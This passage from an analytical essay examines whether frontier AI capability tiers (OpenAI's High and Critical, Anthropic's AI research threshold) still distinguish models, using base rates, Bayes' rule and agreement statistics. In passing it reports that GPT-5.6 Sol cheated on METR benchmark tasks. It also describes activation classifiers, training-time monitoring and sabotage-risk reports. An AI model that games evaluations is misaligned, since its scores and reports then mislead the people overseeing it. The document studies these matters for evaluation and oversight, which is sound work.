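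It is less clear how much more capable Codex-Max was. Irregular found it about equal to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, compared with 11 and 1 for GPT-5. METR's estimate of the time horizon rose only from 2 hours 15 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. Much of the disagreement may come from compaction, which lets the model keep working after it fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI let Codex-Max use up to ten windows in its tests, while Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction. So the rise to 76% partly reflects a better way of using the model, though attackers with access to compaction would have benefited from it too.

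OpenAI said the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", but still classified it below High. It then classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Before that, the label had stayed the same through one large jump and another significant improvement.

### Different safeguards under one label

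OpenAI applies different safeguards to different High models. With GPT-5.6, it introduced activation classifiers, which monitor patterns inside a model as it generates text. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses output to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI runs these classifiers on Sol and Terra but not on Luna.

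Luna shares several safeguards with the other two models. OpenAI trained all three to refuse dangerous requests, and each gives safe responses to 94% or 95% of OpenAI's most severe biology prompts. All three also have an ordinary classifier that picks out sensitive conversations and a second model that reads them and can block an answer. OpenAI attributed the differences in safeguards to the models' "distinct capabilities profile" and required each model's safeguards to be sufficient for that model. Cost may also have played a part, since OpenAI has to train activation classifiers separately for each model and Luna is meant to be cheap.

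ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, show a smaller sign of the same thinking. Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and they sometimes block harmless work. Blocked users can easily retry the request on a less capable model. Offering this option makes sense only if OpenAI thinks the same request is less risky with a weaker model, whether or not that model is also rated High.

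The safeguards on High models have also changed over time. OpenAI said in September that it had strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards "with each successive launch" since the first High model in February. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex did not have the activation classifiers that Sol had five months later. The fact that two models are both High therefore does not mean that they have the same protections.

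### Thresholds named after models

In August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring much closer monitoring of models during training and testing. Detectors check all the text a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It estimated that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running monitored models, which gave it a reason to limit the system's use.

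The cutoff, "models of Sol capability or higher", falls inside the High tier. A reference model is a convenient threshold because staff can run the new model and the old one on the same tests and see which does better, without deciding what score counts as dangerous. But this works only if models can be ranked on a single scale of capability. Terra beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small model but lost to it on every cybersecurity test in the table above. Whether a model like Terra is "of Sol capability" depends on which tests count, and OpenAI did not specify them in its August announcement.

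The name "Sol" is also ambiguous. OpenAI described Sol, Terra and Luna as "durable capability tiers" that would carry over from one generation to the next. These are levels of a product line, and the capability at each level rises as the models improve. A later Sol may be far more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so "Sol capability" is a fixed threshold only if readers know which Sol it refers to.

Claude Opus 4.5 prompted Anthropic to make a similar promise, to report on the risk of sabotage (a model secretly undermining the people using it) for later frontier models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It first did so for Opus 4.6. Both models had ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic judged that neither had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so no tier or threshold then in use separated the two models. The word "clearly" is also open to interpretation. A model slightly better than Opus 4.5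 might not need a report, and a series of small improvements could add up before anyone had to call the difference clear.

### Too coarse, or built for another purpose

One explanation for these decisions is that the tiers had become too coarse, so the companies improvised finer ones. Another is that the tiers were never meant to settle such details. On this view, High means only that a model needs adequate safeguards, and the developer still has to work out which safeguards are adequate for each one.

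The second explanation fits the activation classifiers well. Under its framework, OpenAI assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk from a particular model, and a weaker model may need fewer of them. If Luna's protections are enough for Luna, the High tier has worked as intended, because it required OpenAI to check them.

That explanation fits the monitoring rule less well than coarse tiers do. OpenAI said it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, which suggests that it saw monitoring during training as a new kind of decision. But the framework already required safeguards against a misaligned model at High in cybersecurity, at least when many staff used the model internally. In the same announcement, OpenAI also tied its stricter monitoring of Astra to a tier, the possible Critical rating. If a tier could trigger the stricter rule, a threshold near Sol's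 level could presumably have triggered the ordinary rule, had one existed. However, "Sol capability or higher" may have been little more than shorthand for OpenAI's best models at the time.

Anthropic made its promise because of a different problem. It was becoming less certain whether a model had crossed the AI research threshold. Adding more thresholds of the same kind would not have helped, because staff would have had just as much trouble telling which ones a model had crossed. Comparing each new model with Opus 4.5 was easier, and Anthropic could require the extra report without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

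## Base rates and what a "High" label predicts

When a developer applies a tier as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, it is uncertain whether the model has the dangerous capability. Test scores can show how far apart two models labelled High are, but not how likely either is to have the capability. That likelihood depends partly on how good the developer's testing is and partly on the base rate, the share of models in some stated population that have the capability. The same testing can produce labels that are mostly wrong in one population and almost always right in another.

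### Bayes' rule for tiers

In this section, a "dangerous" model is one whose underlying capability is at or above the threshold for High. Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a labelling rule works. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that get the High label, and specificity is the share of other models that don't.

Write b for the base rate. Out of all models, a fraction equal to sensitivity × b are dangerous and get the label. A further fraction, (1 − specificity) × (1 − b), get the label without being dangerous. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a model with the label is dangerous, so it is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

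PPV = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The same reasoning gives the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that a model placed below High really isn't dangerous:

NPV = specificity × (1 − b) / [specificity × (1 − b) + (1 − sensitivity) × b]

The rule is simpler with odds. If 20% of models are dangerous, the odds that a given model is dangerous are 1 to 4. Learning that the model has the label multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is how many times more likely a dangerous model is to get the label than one that isn't dangerous. With a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become even.

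Lift is PPV divided by b. It is the factor by which the label raises the probability that a model is dangerous, so a lift of 1 means the label doesn't change that probability. Unlike the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the testing, lift also depends on how common dangerous models are.

### One precautionary rule at three base rates

A precautionary rule catches nearly every dangerous model but also raises many false alarms. Suppose its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 60%, which makes the likelihood ratio about 2.4. The table applies this rule to 2,000 hypothetical models, a number chosen to avoid fractions.

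| Base rate | Dangerous, High | Dangerous, below High | Others, High | Others, below High | PPV | Lift | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 760 | 1,140 | 11% | 2.2 | 99.6% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 400 | 600 | 70% | 1.4 | 92% |
| 90% | 1,710 | 90 | 80 | 120 | 96% | 1.06 | 57% |

When 5% of models are dangerous, eight out of nine High labels are false alarms, yet the label more than doubles the probability that a model is dangerous, from 5% to 11%. When 90% are dangerous, nearly every High label is correct, but the label raises the probability only from 90% to 96%. As a capability spreads, the High label is therefore more often right but less informative. A developer who saw its PPV rise from 11% to 96% might conclude that its tests had improved, although the rule is the same in all three rows.

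The "below High" label becomes less reliable as the base rate rises. At a 90% base rate, 90 of the 210 models below High are dangerous, so a customer who chose one of the 210 as the safe option would be wrong 43% of the time. The label is still more informative than "High" at that base rate, because it lowers the probability of danger from 90% to 43%.

Lift covers only the High label, and it overstates how informative the tier is in the first row. Averaged over both labels, the information gained about whether a model is dangerous is 0.05 bits at the 5% base rate, 0.28 bits at 50% and 0.13 bits at 90%. The gain is small at 5% because the reader was already nearly sure that the model wasn't dangerous. By this measure, a tier is most useful when the capability is neither rare nor universal.

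If a developer labels every model High, the label has a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of zero and a likelihood ratio of 1, so its positive predictive value equals the base rate. If 90% of models are dangerous, 90% of the labels are correct even if the developer has tested nothing.

Lift also equals sensitivity divided by the share of all models that get the label. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100%, lift can't exceed 1 divided by that share, a limit we can calculate from published labels without knowing which models are dangerous. All eight models in OpenAI's three main system cards from July to November 2026 were High in biology, so within that group the label had a lift of exactly 1. Three of the eight were Critical in cybersecurity, which allows a lift of at most 2.7, and one was High in AI self-improvement, which allows up to 8. The real values may be far below these limits. For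 example, a label given at random to one model in eight would also have a limit of 8, but its expected lift would be 1.

### Cutting scores and army recruits

The psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen explained in 1955 why the usefulness of a cutting score, the score at which a tester divides people into two groups, depends on base rates. One of their examples was an inventory for screening army recruits. It flagged 55% of the men who would adjust badly to the army and 19% of those who would adjust well. If only 5% of recruits adjust badly, just 13% of the men it flags will be among them. At that base rate, the inventory would classify about 80% of recruits correctly, while predicting that every recruit will adjust well would be correct for 95%.

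By their argument, a positive label is more likely to be right than wrong only if the odds of danger before testing exceed the false alarm rate divided by the sensitivity. For the precautionary rule in the table, this means a base rate above 30%. By a similar calculation, the lower label is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is below 92%. Outside that range, a developer would make fewer mistakes by giving every model the same label.

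A developer has good reason to mind missing a dangerous model far more than adding an unneeded safeguard, and a simple count of mistakes ignores that difference. A low PPV is therefore no objection to a precautionary rule, though it does matter to anyone who reads "High" as a finding about the model.

### A fixed cutoff becomes harder to escape

The table keeps sensitivity and specificity constant as the base rate rises, but a cautious developer probably won't. Suppose it gives the label to any model with at least a 15% chance of being dangerous, which is reasonable if missing a dangerous model is about six times as bad as adding safeguards to a safe one. The more likely the developer thought it was, before testing, that a model was dangerous, the less evidence it needs to reach that cutoff.

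If the developer starts with a 5% probability that a model is dangerous, it applies the label only if the test results are at least 3.4 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If it starts at 50%, it applies the label by default and withholds it only if the results are more than 5.7 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If it starts at 90%, that factor must exceed 51.

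Few tests could provide evidence that strong, least of all tests on which most models get nearly full marks. The developer is as cautious as before, but its specificity falls towards zero, so almost every model gets the label. This is one possible explanation for why every OpenAI flagship since GPT-5 has been in the High tier for biology. A lift of 1.06 at a 90% base rate is then an overestimate, because it assumes that the developer still clears 60% of the models that aren't dangerous.

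### Flagships, all releases or open-weight models

Applying this arithmetic to real tiers requires choosing which models to count. The count could include only flagships or every model that developers release. It could also include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and the modified copies that other people make of them. All three base rates in the table could be true on the same day if 90% of flagships, 50% of all releases and 5% of everything available for download were dangerous, and a High label would then have a different PPV for each population.

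The right base rate depends on what a reader already knows. Someone who knows that a model is a flagship should start from the base rate for flagships, and the label adds little. Someone who knows only the model's name could start from a wider population, and would learn more from the label. A PPV is therefore incomplete unless the population is stated.

The choice affects the upper limits on lift from OpenAI's record. Five of its eight flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra were at High or above in cybersecurity, so the lift of "at least High" could be as large as 1.6. In the second half of 2026, all three flagships were at High or above, and the lift was 1. For Critical, the limit is 2.7 among the eight models in the main system cards and 1.5 among the three flagships. Including five further releases from those months could put the limit between 1.6 and 4.3, depending on their tiers.

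Applying the table's 11% to open-weight models would be a mistake, though, because changing the population changes the rule's accuracy as well as the base rate. Most downloadable models are small and obviously far below the threshold, so developers can clear them easily. Flagships that aren't dangerous may fall just short of the threshold and closely resemble those that are. If specificity were 99% in the wider population, a base rate of 5% would give a PPV of 83% and a lift of nearly 17. Doctors have the same problem when they try out a test on severely ill and perfectly healthy people, then use it on patients with vague symptoms.

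Some open-weight models also have no label, because their developers have not published tiers. Counting an unassessed model as "below High" would attribute to the tier system a judgement that nobody made.

The choice of models also affected the most thorough outside study of Anthropic's research so far. METR used a composite of many benchmarks to estimate how much faster the company's models had been improving since October 2025, and its main analysis gave about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Including the latest unreleased models raised the main figure to about 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). These are rates of progress, not base rates, but they matter for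 a tier because one of Anthropic's thresholds is a factor of two.

### Capability without an outcome to check against

The army in Meehl and Rosen's example could wait to see which recruits adjusted badly, and a doctor can check a screening test against a biopsy. For most dangerous capabilities, nobody can make either kind of check, because the outcome is a catastrophe that the developer is trying to prevent. If the safeguards work, a dangerous model and a safe one may have the same record of harm.

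Cybersecurity comes closest to an exception. When GPT-6 Astra produced working chains of exploits against hardened systems, the experts saw the capability itself, or something very near it. One clear demonstration can establish that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt may only show that the testers didn't elicit it.

In biology, developers rely on proxies. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Teams used the model on research scenarios, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model's help. Yet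 no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked how high the numbers would have to go before the verdict changed. The answer also matters for PPV, because without it there is no standard for judging the verdict right or wrong.

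For AI research, assessors have used the lack of visible consequences as evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The evidence included a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from after the release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

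So the conclusion was probably right but the published argument for it was poor, and counting correct labels would not reveal that. METR's reasoning works fairly well for a model that many people have used for months, but it would be weaker for one that a company keeps to itself, because outsiders wouldn't expect to hear reports in any case.

Without data on outcomes, the labels can't settle the base rate either. OpenAI's eight High ratings in biology would be expected if nearly all its models were dangerous, but also if it rated every model High, however few were dangerous.

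### Less testing for models in lower tiers

Sensitivity is harder to estimate than PPV because it requires finding dangerous models that were not labeled "High", and developers have less reason to look for danger in those models. Estimating PPV only requires following up the models that received the label.

Suppose the same precautionary rule is applied to 200 models, half of them dangerous. It labels 95 dangerous models and 40 safe ones High, leaving 5 dangerous models and 60 safe ones below High. Investigators then examine all 135 High models exhaustively, but only 13 of the 65 below High, and find that 1 of those 13 is dangerous. They now know of 96 dangerous models, 95 of which were labeled High, so sensitivity appears to be 99%. They have shown 52 models to be safe, but only 12 of these were below High, so specificity appears to be 23% when it is really 60%.

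Epidemiologists call this verification bias. The investigators can correct it easily if they chose the 13 at random. Those 13 are a fifth of the lower group, so multiplying the results by five recovers the missing 5 dangerous models and 60 others. This correction doesn't work if they chose models that already looked suspicious or were cheap to test.

Developers test their models unevenly, usually for sensible reasons. OpenAI skipped the tests for Critical in biology on GPT-6 Luna, which may well have been the right decision for that model. Without those tests, however, Luna's placement below Critical adds almost nothing to an estimate of how many Critical models OpenAI would miss.

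Comparing models with each other also makes errors in their assessments correlated. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the AI research threshold and described its abilities in that area as comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 too, so the two verdicts provide less evidence about the company's accuracy than two unrelated ones would.

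Even with perfect testing, there would be too few cases for a precise estimate. If eight unrelated models were proven dangerous and the developer had correctly labelled all eight, the rule's sensitivity could still be as low as 69%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 95% and 60% figures are therefore useful for working out how a rule behaves, but no developer has enough cases to show that its own rule achieves them.

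### Anthropic's AI research threshold

All these difficulties arise in a dispute over whether Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated AI research in 2026. The threshold changed after February, which complicates the dispute. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced the May version on 8 July.

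*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for one model to be able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive price. The second is for the pace of progress to double, so that models improve as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet seen in its data.

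In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Because the threshold was 2, almost any change of method could have moved that indicator above it.

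METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. These positions are compatible, because someone who puts the probability of a crossing at 30% can call it plausible and still think it unlikely. At that probability, a precautionary rule with a 15% cutoff would apply the label, while a rule that required a crossing to be more likely than not would withhold it.

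METR's larger study of Anthropic came out the same day. Most of METR's team thought that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this more broadly, as a pace of development around twice that of a year earlier. Brinsa adds that a rate of about 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

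Even a confirmed factor of two would not be enough to settle the question, because part of the acceleration has to come from AI. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of it by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. In an informal poll, employees reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR considered this very loose evidence. Faster individual work also doesn't necessarily speed up model improvement by the same amount, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

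More access would help outsiders, but it might not end the dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the researchers at both organisations who had seen it were significantly uncertain about it.

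Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, the company filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic stated that it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner quotes the determination as "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

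The previous amendment, dated 2 November, warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The new one, which came soon after, dropped a sentence stating that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

The card and the filing are consistent. The card is about one model, while the filing concerns the second route to the threshold, which depends on the company's progress as a whole. On the first route, the evidence mostly supports the card, in which Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its research staff. METR (2026), which had tested the model through Anthropic's API and recorded its observations on 23 September, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It did consider Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic had similarly judged Mythos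 5.1 to be low risk in this area and well below the company's human researchers and engineers.

Mowshowitz objected to the verdict on the model, pointing to METR's estimate that research at Anthropic was already moving at about 1.9 times its former pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the study and Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her judgement was about the present, so it doesn't conflict with her colleagues' leaning about July. One could measure how often such assessors agree, but they might all make the same error if they rely on the same figures from Anthropic.

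PPV and NPV assume that each model either has the capability or lacks it. The first route fits that assumption, but the second doesn't, because the pace of research is a property of the company rather than of any one model. Anthropic placed all the models it released for general use between mid-July and October 2026 below the AI research threshold. If the test is whether a model could replace the research staff, those labels are probably all correct, and the NPV is about 100%. If the test is the company's pace, and Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, the labels are all wrong and the NPV is zero.

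Under the second test, all of a company's models on a given date have the same true status, so the base rate is either 0% or 100% and no label can have a lift above 1. The threshold can still distinguish one date or company from another, but it can't help anyone choose between two Claude models on sale at the same time. The filing adds little detail, since Anthropic didn't identify the future models it had in mind or estimate how much acceleration it expected from them and when.

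## How to test whether a tier system still separates models

Most tiers, unlike Anthropic's threshold for the pace of its research, are supposed to describe individual models. To test whether they still tell those models apart, an outside analyst needs a measure of capability that doesn't depend on the tier labels. The analyst can then check whether stronger models have higher tiers, whether other assessors would put the same models on each side of a threshold, and whether a change of tier changes what the developer does.

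### Choices to make before looking at the labels

The analyst should choose the models, the period and the yardstick before looking at the labels, because each choice can change the result. OpenAI's cybersecurity labels separate none of the three pairs of models in July's GPT-5.6 family, but they separate two of the three pairs among the flagship models of July to November 2026. An analyst who calculated both figures before choosing a set of models could report either that the tier system had failed or that it was working quite well.

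The list of models has to specify versions. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), people disagreed about whether Claude Mythos Preview was better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.5 partly because Mythos Preview had two versions. An early internal version was about level with GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave to partners in April was much stronger. The analyst also has to decide whether to count fast variants as separate models. TokenFeed reported that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's low-latency Instant models to get a High rating in both cybersecurity and biology. Counting it alongside GPT-5.5 adds another model with the same label.

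The right period depends on the question. An analyst should compare the models available on one date to test whether labels help a customer choose. Successive flagships released over a year or more are better for testing whether labels reflect progress. It also helps to write down in advance how large a difference in capability counts as real, which statistic to use and what result would count as a failure.

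### What each yardstick misses

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that pace held, they gained about 19 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, during the sixteen months in which every OpenAI flagship stayed at High in biology.

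The index measures general ability, though, and a model can be better overall without being more useful to someone making a weapon. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field, and this could easily apply to a model built for biology. Developers can also optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look better than they are.

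The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate Cyber ECI that adds 34 of them. The Cyber ECI matches a cybersecurity tier more closely, but most of the added benchmarks test whether a model can build an exploit for a flaw, while OpenAI's main route to Critical also requires a model to find unknown flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code.

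Evidence from real software was hard to interpret. In May, after Mythos Preview became available to companies securing their own code, 21 organisations' count of serious vulnerabilities was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But spending on finding vulnerabilities had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Ranking models by the Cyber ECI would therefore test only part of what Critical means.

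METR's time horizon is measured in minutes, which anyone can understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. The measure's main limitation for testing a tier system is its tasks, which all involved software engineering or research, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out.

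Tasks are also scarce at the lengths that matter most for comparing frontier models. *How to game the METR plot* objected that only 14 tasks covered horizons of one to four hours, the range frontier models had progressed through in 2025. Models have since passed that range, and longer tasks are even scarcer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

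GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating on some of the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. Sol's place in a ranking could depend entirely on how cheating is scored. It isn't obvious which scoring rule suits a test of danger, since a model that cheats to reach its goal may be more dangerous than one that fails without cheating.

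Tests in the tier's own field are usually the best way to check whether it still separates models. The clearest recent example is the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks, and its designers did not plant a route for attackers to find. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

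The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards. This was the right choice for checking a capability tier, but the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Comparing the models is fair only if they all had the same head start.

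The tiers should also be checked against a test that the developer didn't use to assign them. OpenAI used ExploitBench when it placed Astra at Critical, so agreement between the tier labels and ExploitBench scores partly confirms that OpenAI followed its own evidence. For a cybersecurity tier system, an analyst would do best to choose an outside test like Zero Energy as the main measure and promise to report the Cyber ECI as well, whatever it shows.

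### Rank agreement and tied pairs

With a yardstick in place, the analyst can compare its ranking with the tiers, one pair of models at a time. A pair agrees if the stronger model has the higher tier and is reversed if the weaker one does. If both models are in the same tier, the pair is tied. Call the numbers of these pairs A, R and T, and suppose that no two models have exactly the same score on the yardstick. Three common statistics then differ only in what they divide by:

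- Goodman and Kruskal's gamma = (A − R) / (A + R)
- Kendall's tau-b = (A − R) / √((A + R)(A + R + T))
- Somers' D = (A − R) / (A + R + T)

If nine of ten models are at High and the strongest is at Critical, the Critical model forms nine agreeing pairs with the others, and the remaining 36 pairs are tied. Gamma is 9/9, or a perfect 1.0, while tau-b is 0.45 and Somers' D is 0.2.

| Labels on ten models | Agreeing | Reversed | Tied | Gamma | Tau-b | Somers' D |
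|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five Critical, others High | 25 | 0 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Strongest one Critical, others High | 9 | 0 | 36 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Second strongest Critical, others High | 8 | 1 | 36 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| All High | 0 | 0 | 45 | Undefined | Undefined | 0 |

Gamma ignores tied pairs, so it can't detect crowding. It gives the same perfect score to a ladder that separates 25 pairs and one that separates nine. When every model has the same label, gamma is zero divided by zero, so an analyst who drops undefined results when comparing ladders would drop the worst one.

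Somers' D is more useful here because it equals gamma multiplied by pair separation, so it falls if the labels put models in the wrong order or put too many in the same tier. An analyst should report both factors, since a D of 0.2 could come from tiers that separate few pairs of models but order them all correctly, or from tiers that separate most pairs but order many of them wrongly.

The version of Somers' D in the table divides by the pairs that differ in capability. Statistical software can also calculate it in the other direction, dividing by the pairs that differ in tier. Like gamma, that version ignores pairs that share a tier, so it equals 1.0 for the nine-and-one ladder. Tau-b is the geometric mean of the two versions, which makes it harder to interpret than either.

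Errors in the index used to check the tiers also affect the result. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1 at 142.7 on its index, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3. Gemini is probably ahead, but o1 could be. Epoch's method produces a distribution of plausible scores for each model, so an analyst could draw a set of scores a thousand times, calculate Somers' D for each set and report the range.

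### Would other assessors draw the same line?

A tier system can rank models correctly even if its threshold isn't where the developer meant to put it. To test the threshold, the analyst would ask independent assessors to examine the models and place each one using the published threshold, without seeing the developer's labels. This measures whether different evaluators reach consistent classifications, for which Kasirzadeh uses the standard term "reliability".

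The usual statistic for agreement between two assessors is Cohen's kappa. It compares the share of models on which they agree with the share expected if each had handed out the same number of labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two assessors each place nine of ten models at High and one at Critical, but choose different models for Critical. They agree on eight models, or 80%. By chance, both would say High for 0.9 × 0.9 of the models and Critical for 0.1 × 0.1, giving an expected agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11, slightly worse than chance. If the assessors had each placed five models in each tier and still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.6.

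Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, though the low figure is defensible. The two assessors agree that most models are High, which was easy to guess, but disagree about which model is Critical, the one decision that took judgement. Of their 18 High verdicts, 16 match, and neither of their two Critical verdicts does. Reporting agreement separately for each label, as here, is clearer than reporting either the 80% overall agreement or the kappa of −0.11.

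Kappa also becomes extremely unstable when most models fall in the same tier. If the second assessor had chosen the same exception as the first, kappa would have been 1.0 instead of −0.11. Giving assessors more models close to the threshold fixes this, even if such models are rare in practice. Assessors will agree less often on these models than on the developer's whole range, but their agreement will be a better guide to how well people can apply the threshold.

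Vague wording will limit agreement between assessors, however good they are. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and two experts could watch the same demonstration and disagree about "many". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies and gave every one less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many of the thresholds rested on subjective words such as "severe".

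### A test informs only near its own difficulty

Assessors also need tests of the right difficulty, and item response theory explains why. Psychometricians developed the theory to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a version in which a model's expected score depends on its capability θ, the test's difficulty d and a slope a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

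A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on its index. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steep slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a shallow slope of 0.08.

| Model improves from | ARC-AGI score | WeirdML score |
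|---|---|---|
| 145 to 150 | 48% to 72% | 49% to 59% |
| 165 to 170 | 98.4% to 99.4% | 83% to 88% |

A five-point improvement in capability raises a model's ARC-AGI score by 24 points if the model is near the test's difficulty, but by only one point if it is far above that level. WeirdML is worse than ARC-AGI at telling apart two models near 145, but it still separates models reasonably well at 165.

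For a single right-or-wrong question, the information about θ is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. The information is greatest at P = 50%. At 99% it is about 25 times smaller, so a developer would need about 25 times as many questions to measure a model with the same precision.

A tier label works like a single test question whose difficulty is the threshold. Models far above the High threshold all get the same label, just as strong students all get an easy question right. Better testing at that threshold won't separate these models, and neither will tests for Critical while they all still fail.

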